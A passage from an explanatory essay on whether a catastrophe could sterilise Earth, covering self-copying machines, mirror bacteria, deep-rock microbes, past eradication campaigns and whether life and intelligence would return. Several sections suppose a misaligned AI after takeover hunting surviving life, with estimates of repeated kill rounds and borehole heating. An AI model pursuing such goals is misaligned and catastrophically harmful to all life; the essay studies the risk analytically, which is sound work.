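Drexler later played down the risk of an accident. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology does not need free-living replicators. Factories fixed in place and fed with prepared chemicals could make the same products, and could not move about or live off natural materials. Somebody could still build a dangerous replicator, but only on purpose, with great difficulty and little to gain. They thought building one should be banned, and that new weapons were a more pressing concern. These points make an accident much less likely, but they do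 not rule out deliberate use by someone who wants the destruction, or by a misaligned superintelligence with its own use for such machines.

Nobody has built anything like the machines Freitas analysed. RepRap, a 3D printer designed to copy itself, prints many of its own plastic parts, but people must supply the motors and electronics and assemble it. Industry as a whole can reproduce itself, though so far only with human labour and a worldwide supply of parts. Only living things gather raw materials and copy themselves completely, which is one reason scientists have recently worried more about an engineered organism.

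### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins mostly from left-handed ones. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria in which all these molecules are reversed. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* notes that nobody has reported one that reproduces, and that none could evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. Life has probably never encountered mirror bacteria, so its long survival is not evidence that they would be harmless.

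In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some had hoped to make mirror bacteria, and most had doubted that the risk was serious. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. They might therefore miss a mirror bacterium, letting it multiply unchecked inside an animal or plant. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

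The 38 scientists were also worried about ecosystems. Viruses kill many bacteria, and single-celled predators eat many more. A virus has to use its victim's molecular machinery to reproduce, so an ordinary virus could not infect a mirror bacterium, and predators might be unable to digest one. But mirror bacteria could not use much of the food that other organisms leave behind. *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides that some of the scientists presented, describes the overall effect as a somewhat lower birth rate and a substantially lower death rate.

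A population grows at the rate r = b − d, where b and d are the rates at which its members divide and die. If ordinary bacteria in a patch of soil divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, their number stays constant. Mirror bacteria that divided half as often but died a tenth as often would grow at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per day and double every 1.7 days. These numbers are invented, but they show how an organism that feeds badly could still spread if almost nothing killed it.

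How far mirror bacteria could spread would depend heavily on what they could eat. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) explains that some nutrients, including carbon dioxide, have no handedness, and that many bacteria can live on such nutrients alone. A lack of food would therefore not keep mirror bacteria out of every habitat.

The damage could then spread through the food web. Ordinary organisms are bad at breaking down mirror molecules, so nutrients might build up in remains that few of them could use. The slides list extinctions, ruined habitats and effects on nutrient cycling. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes the 300-page technical report behind the warning, which says that mirror organisms could drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. Adamala and colleagues think medicines and resistant crops could protect only a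 fraction of what is at risk, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

### Reasons for doubt

Some scientists think the immune system would cope with mirror organisms. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be less dangerous than drug-resistant germs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *biological risk from the mirror world* gave less than a 1% chance that a mirror bacterium would be a meaningfully worse human pathogen than the bacterium it copied. The commenter argued that the body selects antibodies from a huge library and can make them against many kinds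 of unnatural substances.

The evidence conflicts. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies, because cells struggle to cut them into the pieces that alert the immune system. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work, but considers the evidence on immunity less certain. Expert opinion has also changed. According to the LessWrong post, the geneticist George Church said in 2010 that mirror germs could not infect people, but signed the warning in 2024.

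Even if the sceptics are right about antibodies, their argument applies mostly to humans and other vertebrates. Insects and plants do not make antibodies, and the defences they do have are less well studied. Medicines would also do little to protect a forest.

Doubts about whether mirror bacteria could live in the wild matter more for the biosphere. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a September 2025 workshop, reports that participants did not know whether mirror organisms would survive in natural environments, how well they would compete for nutrients, or whether natural predators could eat them. Some mirror-image amino acids already occur in nature, including in the cell walls of ordinary bacteria, so the remains of mirror organisms might be partly digestible. Researchers cannot release a mirror bacterium to find out, so they have to rely on tests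 of single molecules, which are weak evidence about a whole organism in living soil.

### Where the discussions stand

Scientists disagree about the danger, but most see little reason to take the risk. Participants at an Institut Pasteur conference in June 2025 concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to Ireland, but none was in place in February 2026.

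The National Academies neither endorsed nor rejected the warning. Their workshop was not meant to produce a consensus. According to the proceedings, one participant thought that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and another thought it premature to decide on measures to reduce the risk.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board takes a firmer position in *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General that BBC Science Focus dates to March 2026. The brief rates the risks of single mirror molecules as low, since these cannot reproduce, and notes that they may be useful as medicines. It describes the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and calls for action, such as a global forum to agree on red lines, well before anyone could create such an organism. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026)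 urge American policymakers to start work on laws and treaties now because these take a long time.

Nobody will probably be able to create mirror life for some time. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) describes it as possible within the next ten to 30 years, while a scientific advice note from the UK government calls its creation "extremely difficult if even possible".

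### Would the worst case be sterilisation?

Headlines such as The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* go well beyond the warning, and other articles have repeated the phrase. Adamala and colleagues write about a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, and the slides about a substantial fraction of multicellular life. On the scale of four losses used at the start, the worst case they describe could include human extinction and part of the loss of complex life, but many animals and plants would survive.

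Microbes would be much safer from mirror bacteria than animals would. A mirror bacterium might kill an animal by multiplying in its tissues, but it could not multiply inside a bacterium its own size. It could harm ordinary microbes mainly by taking their food, or by killing the plants and animals they live on. Microbes that eat the remains of ordinary organisms would have an advantage over mirror competitors, because most of that food has the handedness they are adapted to.

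Deep methanogens would not have this advantage. They live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, neither of which has a handedness, so a mirror version could compete with them on equal terms. If one somehow reached deep rock, the two kinds would probably share the hydrogen, or one would replace the other.

Even if mirror bacteria replaced all other life, the Earth would not be sterile, because the bacteria would themselves be alive and might in time evolve into many new species. An organism could sterilise a planet only by killing everything else and then dying out too, perhaps after using up something it needs to survive.

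Self-copying machines could in principle kill everything on the Earth's surface. Freitas's calculation does not establish that they would, since shortages might stop them before they had consumed everything. Machines that ran only on biomass would also run out of fuel once they had consumed it all, so they could continue to occupy the surface only by switching to another energy source, such as sunlight. Microbes deep underground would survive unless the machines also heated or removed the rock.

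### When oxygen poisoned the Earth

The rise of oxygen, mentioned earlier as a partial precedent for machines that alter the planet, is a closer precedent for a self-copying organism. Geologists call it the Great Oxidation and date it to around 2.4 billion years ago. Cyanobacteria caused it by using sunlight to split water, which releases oxygen as waste. Earlier microbes that lived on sunlight needed scarcer ingredients, such as hydrogen, dissolved iron or sulphur compounds. Cyanobacteria needed only water, which was almost everywhere, and their descendants spread across the Earth's sunlit surface.

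Oxygen forms reactive molecules that damage any cell without defences against them. Nobody knows how many kinds of microbe died out when oxygen levels rose, because single cells leave few fossils and geologists know about the event mainly from chemical changes in rocks.

Much of the deep ocean stayed almost free of oxygen for more than a billion years, which left plenty of habitat for organisms that could not tolerate oxygen. Some of them, including methanogens, survive today. A self-copying organism that produced oxygen therefore took over the surface and changed the whole planet's air without displacing its predecessors.

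The rise of oxygen suggests that some life would survive in refuges, but it is less reassuring about life on the surface. Oxygen built up over millions of years, which gave microbes time to evolve defences, whereas Freitas's machines would do their damage within months or years. Cyanobacteria also benefited other life, because they were edible and the oxygen they released let other organisms get far more energy from food, as animals do. Mirror bacteria might eventually become food too, if ordinary microbes evolved to digest them. Drexler's inedible machines would be worse, because organisms that could neither eat them nor live on their waste would survive only where the machines did not go.

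## Whether anything could reach the last survivors

An asteroid strikes only once, whereas an AI with its own industry could look for survivors, change its methods and attack again. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* compares such a system to a technological civilisation, whose effects, unlike a bomb's, are not limited to a blast radius. This difference matters a great deal for people, but microbes are much more numerous and harder to find.

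### Repeated killing

The Earth holds about 10³⁰ microbial cells. Suppose that an AI had a treatment that killed all but one in a million of them, and that each repeat did the same to whatever was left. After n rounds, the number of survivors would be

10³⁰ × (10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

One round would leave 10²⁴ cells, five would leave about one, and a sixth would almost certainly finish the job.

The formula assumes that every cell runs the same risk in every round. In practice, the survivors of the first round would mostly be cells in sheltered places, and the second round would miss them too. If a fraction s of all cells live where the treatment cannot reach, the number left is

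10³⁰ × [s + (1 − s)(10⁻⁶)ⁿ],

which never falls below 10³⁰ × s. If only one cell in a billion has shelter, 10²¹ cells survive any number of rounds. The AI would need a new treatment that reached the places the old one had missed.

The sheltered fraction could be much larger than that. If an AI killed everything on the surface, much of the deep biosphere would eventually starve, but microbes living on hydrogen from radiolysis would not. *Potential For Liquid Water Biochemistry Deep Under The Surfaces Of The Moon* (2020) estimates that this hydrogen could support at most about 3% of the Earth's subsurface biomass. That is still up to 10²⁸ cells, and the estimate leaves out hydrogen from other reactions in rock.

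Survivors can also multiply between rounds. Twenty doublings make up a millionfold loss, which would take well-fed *E. coli* less than seven hours. Deep microbes would probably need thousands of years, judging by how slowly they replace their living mass today. That would give an AI plenty of time between rounds. Bradley, Arndt and colleagues (2020) modelled the energy available to microbes in seabed mud laid down over the past 2.6 million years in *Widespread energy limitation to life in global subseafloor sediments*. The median cell lives on 3.3 × 10⁻²⁰ watts, and they think it unlikely that cells can keep dividing in most of the mud.

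However, these cells are short of energy partly because they share it with so many others. If a treatment killed all but one in a million and left the food behind, each survivor might have up to a million times as much power, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts. According to *Sources and Fluxes of Organic Carbon and Energy to Microorganisms*, oxygen-breathing microbes in laboratory cultures each need about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts on average just to stay alive. The survivors could have energy to spare for growth if the food could reach them through the mud.

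They might not need other species either. *Microbial ecology of the deep terrestrial subsurface* reports that over 99% of the DNA in groundwater from 2.8 km down in South Africa's Mponeng gold mine came from the bacterium *Desulforudis audaxviator*. Its genome seems to contain everything it needs to take up carbon and nitrogen and make all its own amino acids. If an AI missed a single pocket like this one, the species could survive there alone.

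### What successful eradications had in common

People have deliberately eradicated two diseases. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and international agencies declared the same of rinderpest, a cattle plague, in 2011. Smallpox infected only humans, caused an obvious rash and died out unless it spread to someone new within a few weeks. Health workers could find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, and two years without a case were enough to show that the disease had gone. Rinderpest also caused obvious illness, and one vaccine protected cattle against every strain. Laboratories still hold samples of both viruses, so neither campaign destroyed all of the virus it targeted.

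Conservationists have cleared rats from many islands. The largest is South Georgia in the South Atlantic, where helicopters spread poisoned bait over more than 1,000 square kilometres. Glaciers helped by dividing the island into areas that rats could not move between. In 2018, after a survey with sniffer dogs, the project team declared the island free of rodents. A similar operation against mice on Gough Island, also in the South Atlantic, failed in 2021, and people saw a live mouse within months.

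Other campaigns have come close to success and stalled. The effort to eradicate polio began in 1988, and the wild virus now spreads continuously only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases there by late October, compared with 21 in all of 2025. Afghan officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026) describes plans for both countries to vaccinate during the same week, with a target of more than 45 million children in Pakistan. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the two countries' 53 cases in 2026 probably represent around 10,000 infections, most of which nobody noticed.

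Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, is even closer to eradication. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports ten human cases worldwide in 2025. But the worm also infects dogs, so it can persist where no person has it. A pest cleared from only part of its range can also return. The United States eliminated the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living flesh, decades ago by releasing sterile males, but the fly survived in South America and has spread north again. CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reports 45 detections in the United States by August 2026.

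The successful campaigns each had a single target that was easy to detect and had few places to hide. None of this is true of deep life. Vidal and colleagues write that the subsurface may hold up to a trillion species. González-Rosales and colleagues sorted genomes from deep groundwater into 2,255 groups, each roughly a species, and about 1,000 of these appear to be new. *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface* found no reliable predictor of how many species a site will have, so a searcher could not easily tell from the surface which rock to check most carefully.

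Deep microbes also give off almost no heat. Freitas hoped satellites could find self-copying machines by their warmth. Bradley and colleagues estimate that all the microbes in the seabed mud they modelled use 37 gigawatts, roughly a five-hundredth of what humanity uses. Spread over the sea floor, that is about 0.0001 watts per square metre, hundreds of times less than the heat rising from the Earth's interior.

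### Microbes in clean rooms

NASA builds spacecraft in rooms where it filters the air and cleans with detergents, ultraviolet light and hydrogen peroxide. Schultz, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic insights into novel extremotolerant bacteria isolated from the NASA Phoenix mission*, sequenced 215 strains of bacteria from the floor of one such room, where NASA had prepared a Mars lander. Of these, 53 belonged to 26 species that nobody had described before. Researchers had isolated eight of the 53 after 15 minutes at 80°C and five after a dose of ultraviolet light. The new species contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in later surveys of NASA clean rooms.

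This is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because people keep carrying microbes into these rooms and NASA aims only to keep numbers low. It is more relevant as evidence about detection. *Effects of simulated space environmental conditions on cleanroom microbes* explains that NASA measures cleanliness largely by growing bacterial spores in culture. Tirumalai, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Tersicoccus phoenicis (Actinobacteria), a spacecraft clean room isolate, exhibits dormancy*, studied a clean-room species that forms no spores but can go dormant, staying alive without growing in culture. NASA's usual test could miss it for either reason. An AI could use better tests, but it would have to find cells inside solid rock.

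People can reliably sterilise small objects. Hospitals heat surgical instruments in steam at about 121°C. The heat reaches every surface within minutes, so nobody has to find the microbes first.

### Too little energy for small machines

Freitas concluded that rock holds too little energy for self-copying machines to search it for survivors, even though they could be as small as microbes and fit through the same cracks. He estimates that radioactive decay in the crust supplies about 10⁻⁷ watts per cubic metre, while the machine designs need at least 10⁵. Geologists usually put the heat from decay in continental rock nearer 10⁻⁶, which is still a hundred billion times too little. There may be oil and gas at depth, but there is no oxygen to burn them with.

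| What uses or supplies the power | Watts per cubic metre | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying machines | 10⁵ to 10⁹ | Freitas |
| Living things in general | 10² to 10⁶ | Freitas |
| Seabed mud in shallow coastal water | Up to 10⁻³ | Bradley and colleagues |
| Seabed mud 2.6 million years old | About 10⁻⁸ | Bradley and colleagues |
| Radioactive decay in rock | 0.3 to 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | Freitas |

Mud under the open ocean holds no more food for microbes than rock does. LaRowe and Amend (2015) calculated in *Power limits for microbial life* that food in the sediment at a South Pacific site supplies between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶ watts per cubic metre.

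These figures are not directly comparable, because those for machines and organisms are per cubic metre of machine or organism, and the others are per cubic metre of rock or mud. At the low end of Freitas's range, a machine one micrometre across would need 10⁻¹³ watts. That is as much power as radioactive decay releases in a cubic centimetre of rock, a trillion times the machine's volume. The machine could hardly collect all of it, but some energy is there.

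Deep microbes also live on much less power than Freitas assumed life needs. A cell of 0.1 cubic micrometres that used Bradley and colleagues' median power would run at about 0.3 watts per cubic metre, hundreds of times less than the lowest value in Freitas's range for living things. So Freitas's argument rules out fast machines in deep rock, but not machines that use as little power as the microbes already there.

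Such machines would copy themselves extremely slowly. One with the same volume as that cell would weigh about 10⁻¹⁶ kg. At Freitas's 100 million joules per kilogram, building a copy would take 10⁻⁸ joules, or nearly 10,000 years at the median cell's power. Starting from one machine, matching the number of microbes under the continents would take 97 doublings, or almost a million years. Finney's more efficient machines would need about 100,000 years, which is no faster than heating the planet from above. Releasing many machines at once would save some of that time if they could reach the right places.

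Moving takes energy too. *Physical Constraints on Motility with Applications to Possible Life on Mars* (2021) notes that most deep microbes stay where they are and live on close to the minimum power they need to survive. It estimates that there are 7.8 × 10¹⁴ of them under an average square metre of the Earth's surface. If they were spread evenly through 3.5 km of rock, there would be one about every 0.2 mm. A machine that fed on microbes might get enough energy at first, though without oxygen it could extract only a little of the energy in each. As it killed them, the remaining microbes would be farther apart, and it would probably run out of energy before it found the last ones.

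Even drifting through the ground is difficult. Freitas cites field tests in which engineers injected bacteria underground to break down pollution and struggled to get the bacteria to travel through aquifers. The cells carry a negative charge and stick to positively charged iron oxides. Machines could have a different coating, but they would still have to pass through pores and cracks, some of which are dead ends.

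A machine could avoid the energy shortage by bringing its own fuel or drawing power through a cable. It would then depend on supplies from the surface, and the search would become a vast drilling operation.

### How much of the deep biosphere anyone has seen

Vidal and colleagues write that only "a minute portion" of the rock in this habitat has been sampled. Few sites allow repeat visits, so most studies describe a community at a single moment. The continental scientific drilling programme has supported about 60 projects, and the retirement of a leading drill ship, the *JOIDES Resolution*, has made it harder to reach the seabed.

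In González-Rosales and colleagues' collection, 81% of the DNA sequence data comes from three places: a geyser in the United States, a laboratory in Swedish bedrock and another in Swiss clay. None of it comes from South America, Australia or Antarctica.

Even less is known about the volcanic rock under the seabed mud. McMahon and Parnell cite a 2010 model in which the rock could hold 200 billion tonnes of carbon in living cells, while an estimate based on the few available cell counts is 0.5 to 5 billion tonnes. The lower estimate looks more likely, but anyone searching the rock for survivors would want to know which was right before starting.

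An AI could drill far more than people have, but proving that nothing was left alive would still be hard. If n random samples are all lifeless, we can be 95% confident only that less than about 3/n of the rock is inhabited. The top 5 km of the crust contains about 2.6 billion cubic kilometres of rock, so after a million lifeless samples, as much as 7,800 cubic kilometres could still contain microbes, even if each test were perfect.

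### How well its parts connect

Something that could survive and drift in groundwater might reach most deep microbes. McMahon and Parnell report that sedimentary rocks contain about 15 times as much groundwater as crystalline rocks such as granite, and probably have correspondingly more life. Water also generally moves more easily through porous sediment than through granite.

The hardest survivors to reach would be those in isolated pockets of underground water. Some water in South Africa has had no contact with the surface for over a billion years, and Vidal and colleagues report similar water in Canada. A machine or virus that travelled by groundwater could not have entered these pockets in that time unless someone drilled into them. Their isolation would also keep out a competing organism, such as a mirror-image methanogen.

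The near-identical *Desulforudis* genomes from three continents are also evidence of isolation. *Evolutionary stasis of a deep subsurface microbial lineage* compared 126 partial genomes, each from a single cell, with several fuller ones and found that they matched at more than 99.2% of their DNA. The paper rejected contaminated samples and recent spread between the continents as explanations. It concluded that the species had hardly evolved since its populations separated, probably because it copies and repairs its DNA unusually accurately.

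If that is right, even a very successful deep microbe has no quick route between continents. The conclusion is surprising and deserves some caution, because an undiscovered route would also produce near-identical genomes. The species' genetic uniformity might make it easier to target than most, but there are thousands of others.

### Killing without searching

Keeping the surface hot for about 100,000 years would kill even the microbes in pockets that no water reaches, without the AI having to find them. Stripping away the top few kilometres of crust would also kill them. For both methods, the AI's ability to keep working matters much more than its ability to search.

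An AI that could drill would not have to wait that long, because it could heat the rock from many boreholes. If the holes were 100 metres apart, no rock would be more than 71 metres from one, and heat would cross that distance in about 160 years. The lower rock is already warm, so bringing the top 5 km to 140°C would take roughly 4 × 10²⁶ joules, an eighth of the energy needed to vaporise the oceans.

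The 100,000-year wait therefore applies to heating from above, not to every engineered system. But the faster method would need an industry on the scale of the planet. It would require about 50 billion holes, including those under the sea. If each were 5 km deep, their combined length would be about 1,700 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Delivering the heat in 160 years would take about 4,000 times humanity's present power use.

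### Findings that would change the estimate

Deeper life would be harder to kill. *Swansong Biospheres* (2012) puts the 122°C limit for life at an average depth of about 3.5 km, but cites microbes from 5.3 km down in volcanic or similar rock, where the crust was presumably cooler than average. Heat from the surface takes more than twice as long to spread 5.3 km as 3.5 km. If drilling in old, cool crust confirmed that living communities were common at such depths, an engineered system would have to keep the surface hot for longer. About 30,000 years might be enough if most rock below one kilometre turned out to be lifeless.

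The most useful evidence about isolation would be how long microbes have lived in very old water. If they have been there as long as the water has, sealed pockets could preserve life for longer than the Sun will keep the Earth habitable. If they arrived recently through natural cracks, a machine might be able to use the same routes. If they came in with a mine or a borehole, that would suggest some sealed pockets were lifeless until people opened them, so an AI would have fewer places to reach.

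## Whether life would return afterwards

The life that returns after a catastrophe depends mostly on what has survived elsewhere. An interview with the philosopher Toby Ord in Big Think gives the small example of white-throated rails, which flew from Madagascar to Aldabra, an atoll with no predators. Their descendants lost the ability to fly, and drowned when the sea rose over the atoll. After the sea fell, more rails arrived from Madagascar, and their descendants also became flightless. Flightlessness could evolve again so easily because the new arrivals were already almost the same bird.

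Survivors of a global catastrophe have much more to replace than survivors of a local one. Plankton bloomed within years of the Chicxulub impact, and fossils from Colorado suggest that the largest mammals there were back to about their former size within 100,000 years, but the number of species worldwide took roughly 10 million years to recover. After the Permian extinction, most ecosystems took 5 to 10 million years to recover, though ammonoids, shelled relatives of squid, diversified again within about two million years. Ten million years is around 1% of the time the Earth probably has left before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

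If only deep microbes survived, springs, vents and erosion would bring some of them to the surface once it was habitable. Those that live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide could feed themselves there, but there might be no photosynthesis for a very long time. Gaidos and Selsis expect an impact that vaporised the oceans to wipe out photosynthetic life. Biologists have found cyanobacteria about 600 metres down in Spanish rock, apparently living on hydrogen. Some of these might survive while the surface was dark or frozen, but the heat from a vaporised ocean would reach them. Without photosynthesis, rocks and volcanic gases would use up the oxygen in the air within several million years, and animals could not evolve again until something replenished it.

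### Whether intelligence would evolve again

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life. This is odd, because nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. On this view, most planets run out of time before observers evolve, and the few that produce them tend to do so late.

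He suggested that evolution had to pass through several "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. If n such steps must happen in order and each takes β years on average, the chance of completing them all within t years is about

(t/β)ⁿ / n!,

as long as t is much shorter than β. Carter first proposed one or two hard steps. When climate models shortened the Earth's expected future, the best estimate rose, and his own update has the title *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

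*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. The table applies the formula to these steps, allowing a billion years and assuming that each step is only moderately hard, taking 5 billion years on average.

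| What survives | Steps to repeat | Time taken originally | Chance of intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes and other animals | 1 | About 7 million years from the split with chimpanzees | 1 in 5 |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 2 | At least 1.6 billion years | 1 in 50 |
| Cyanobacteria and other surface microbes | 3 | At least 2.4 billion years | 1 in 750 |
| Deep microbes only | 4 | At least 3.5 billion years | 1 in 15,000 |
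| Nothing | 5 | Up to 4.4 billion years | 1 in 375,000 |

These chances are illustrative, because nobody knows β. If β were ten times longer, the chance for deep microbes would be 1 in 150 million. The chances also depend strongly on how much time is left. Ord estimates that complex life has only about 500 million years left, and using that figure would cut the chance for deep microbes sixteenfold. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) puts the collapse of the biosphere, from lack of carbon dioxide, roughly 100 million years away, far sooner than in most models.

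Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate β, the typical wait for a step, from the dates of n past steps. Observers exist only where every step happened in time, so the paper divides the likelihood of the observed dates by the chance of completing all the steps within the Earth's habitable lifetime, L. When β is very large, the likelihood is about 1/βⁿ and the chance of completing the steps is about (L/β)ⁿ/n!. Their ratio is n!/Lⁿ, which doesn't depend on β. A typical wait of a trillion years therefore fits the Earth's history about as well as a wait of a trillion trillion years.

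"The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare" concludes that the expected waits for key evolutionary transitions, including the origin of life, probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. This conclusion depends a good deal on the paper's starting assumption, which gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of waiting time. Raising the longest wait allowed would make long waits look more likely, and the paper acknowledges that an upper limit is hard to choose without controversy.

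The same selection effect weakens the argument that intelligence would probably evolve again because humans appeared only 66 million years after the dinosaurs died. If the average wait were even twice that long, intelligence would be more than 99.9% likely to evolve again within a billion years. But any observer looking back will find that the last step happened in time. Catastrophes could make the steps look quicker still. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, model disasters that undo a step. If such disasters are common, observers will tend to appear where several steps happened to fit between two of them, however unlikely each step was.

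Mills and colleagues doubt that any of the steps was improbable. People think they were hard partly because each seems to have happened only once, but some may have happened at other times too and left no trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did the same. Biologists know of only three such species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know this had happened twice. A step might also have happened only once because the organisms that took it first kept others from taking it.

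The long wait for humans could then be due to geology. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 9% of the Earth's history. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, but their alternative is reasonable, and it makes a second evolution of intelligence more likely. A catastrophe that killed the lineages that won out the first time would leave room for others. Oxygen might also build up faster the second time if the original delay came from heat in the young Earth's interior, which has since cooled. But oxygen took nearly two billion years to rise from its first lasting appearance to near-modern levels, and the brightening Sun would probably cut short a second rise at that pace.

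The prospects are much better if animals survive. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that crows, dolphins and octopuses evolved forms of intelligence separately, so something like human intelligence could well appear again. Big Think calls this an "overwhelmingly safe bet" within 500 million years. That confidence is hard to justify, because many clever animals have evolved but only one lineage has built a technological civilisation. In the same article, Ord calls re-evolution a safety net but "a much smaller chance than people imagine".

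### Rocks that fall back

After an impact that killed everything on the planet, life might return in rocks that the impact had thrown into space. *A trampoline effect occurring in the stages of planetary reseeding* (2020) cites a 2003 calculation by Wells and colleagues for an impactor 300 km across, moving at 30 km per second. A substantial amount of the debris would fall back within 3,000 to 5,000 years. For one microbe to survive that long, a kilogram of rock would need to start with 1,000 to 100,000 microbes. The continental crust has more than enough on average, about 100 million per kilogram if 2 × 10²⁹ cells are spread through its top 5 km.

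Steam from a vaporised ocean would last about 3,000 years, so some rocks would fall back to Earth too early to reseed it, but others would land much later. *Seeding Life on the Moons of the Outer Planets via Lithopanspermia* (2013) found that a given rock's chance of having hit the Earth again keeps rising substantially for the first few hundred thousand years.

The microbes would have to survive launch, space and landing. Gaidos and Selsis cite laboratory experiments in which bacteria and spores withstood shock and acceleration like those of being thrown off a planet. *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return* (Kurosawa, Genda and colleagues, 2019) uses an estimate that about a tenth would survive launch from Mars. Leaving the Earth takes more than twice the speed, so a smaller share might survive.

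In space, radiation is the main danger. Kurosawa and colleagues studied microbes that might have reached the moons of Mars. They estimated that radiation would sterilise the top layer of soil there within 2,000 years, and soil 10 cm down within 2 million years. These estimates are based on a very small virus, the most radiation-resistant of the organisms tested, so bacteria would probably die sooner. The estimates still suggest that a large rock could protect some microbes for the few thousand years they would need to survive.

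For the landing, they used experiments in which researchers packed microbes into small basalt cylinders and fired them into imitation moon soil at 0.5 to 2.2 km per second. They fitted the share that survived as

N/N₀ = exp(−9.5 × 10⁻⁶ V^1.8),

where V is the speed in metres per second. About 9% survive at 1 km per second and one in 4,000 at 2 km per second. The results varied widely, and other experiments that used softer targets found a few survivors above 5 km per second.

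Landing on Earth is gentler than landing on an airless moon, because air would slow a 10 kg rock to about 100 metres per second, a speed at which the formula gives 96% survival. Smaller rocks may burn up and much larger ones hit the ground hard, but according to *Lithopanspermia in Star Forming Clusters*, 10 kg rocks are safe for the microbes inside. Reseeding after an impact therefore looks plausible, although these experiments tested one stage at a time.

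Reseeding would help much less after other catastrophes. A brightening Sun would launch no rocks into space, and the surface would never recover. Machines that heated the planet might miss rocks launched by an earlier impact, but impacts large enough to launch many are usually millions of years apart.

Gaidos and Selsis suggest that rocks from a neighbouring planet could also reseed the Earth with life, the fastest arriving in a few years. They raise the possibility that a planet needs a habitable neighbour to keep its life over the long run. Nobody has found life on Mars or Venus, so neither can be relied on to reseed the Earth now.

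### A second origin of life

If no microbes came back, life would have to begin again from chemistry. It seems to have begun quickly the first time, since the Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago and there are possible signs of life from 4.1 billion years ago. But this may not mean that life begins easily, because if intelligence takes around 4 billion years to evolve, it would appear only on planets where life started early.

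Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allows for this by comparing a hypothesis in which life usually starts fast with one in which it usually starts slowly. For the dates that matter here, the odds in favour of a fast start are at least

T / 2t,

where T is the lifespan of the biosphere, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of 3.8 to 1, and the possible signs from 4.1 billion give 8.7 to 1. A recent genetic study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, which raises the odds to 13 to 1. Statisticians usually call anything above 10 to 1 strong evidence. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, counts our existence as evidence too, and puts the probability that life starts fast above 0.91.

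Other researchers are less convinced. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) cites an analysis by Spiegel and Turner, who found that with only one example, the answer depends mostly on what one assumes beforehand. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) compares three formulas researchers have applied to the same evidence. Kipping's result also depends on the genetic date, which he warns may not stand up to scrutiny. Without it, the result falls below the usual threshold for strong evidence.

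Even if life first arose quickly, it might not arise again, because the sterilised Earth's air might differ from the early Earth's. In Stanley Miller's 1953 experiment, electric sparks produced amino acids in a mixture of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water vapour. Gaidos and Selsis report that such experiments produce few organic molecules when they use the gases that volcanoes probably gave off once the Earth's core had formed. They also describe other possible sources of these molecules, including meteorites and hot springs on the sea floor. Leftover oxygen would also be an obstacle until rocks absorbed it.

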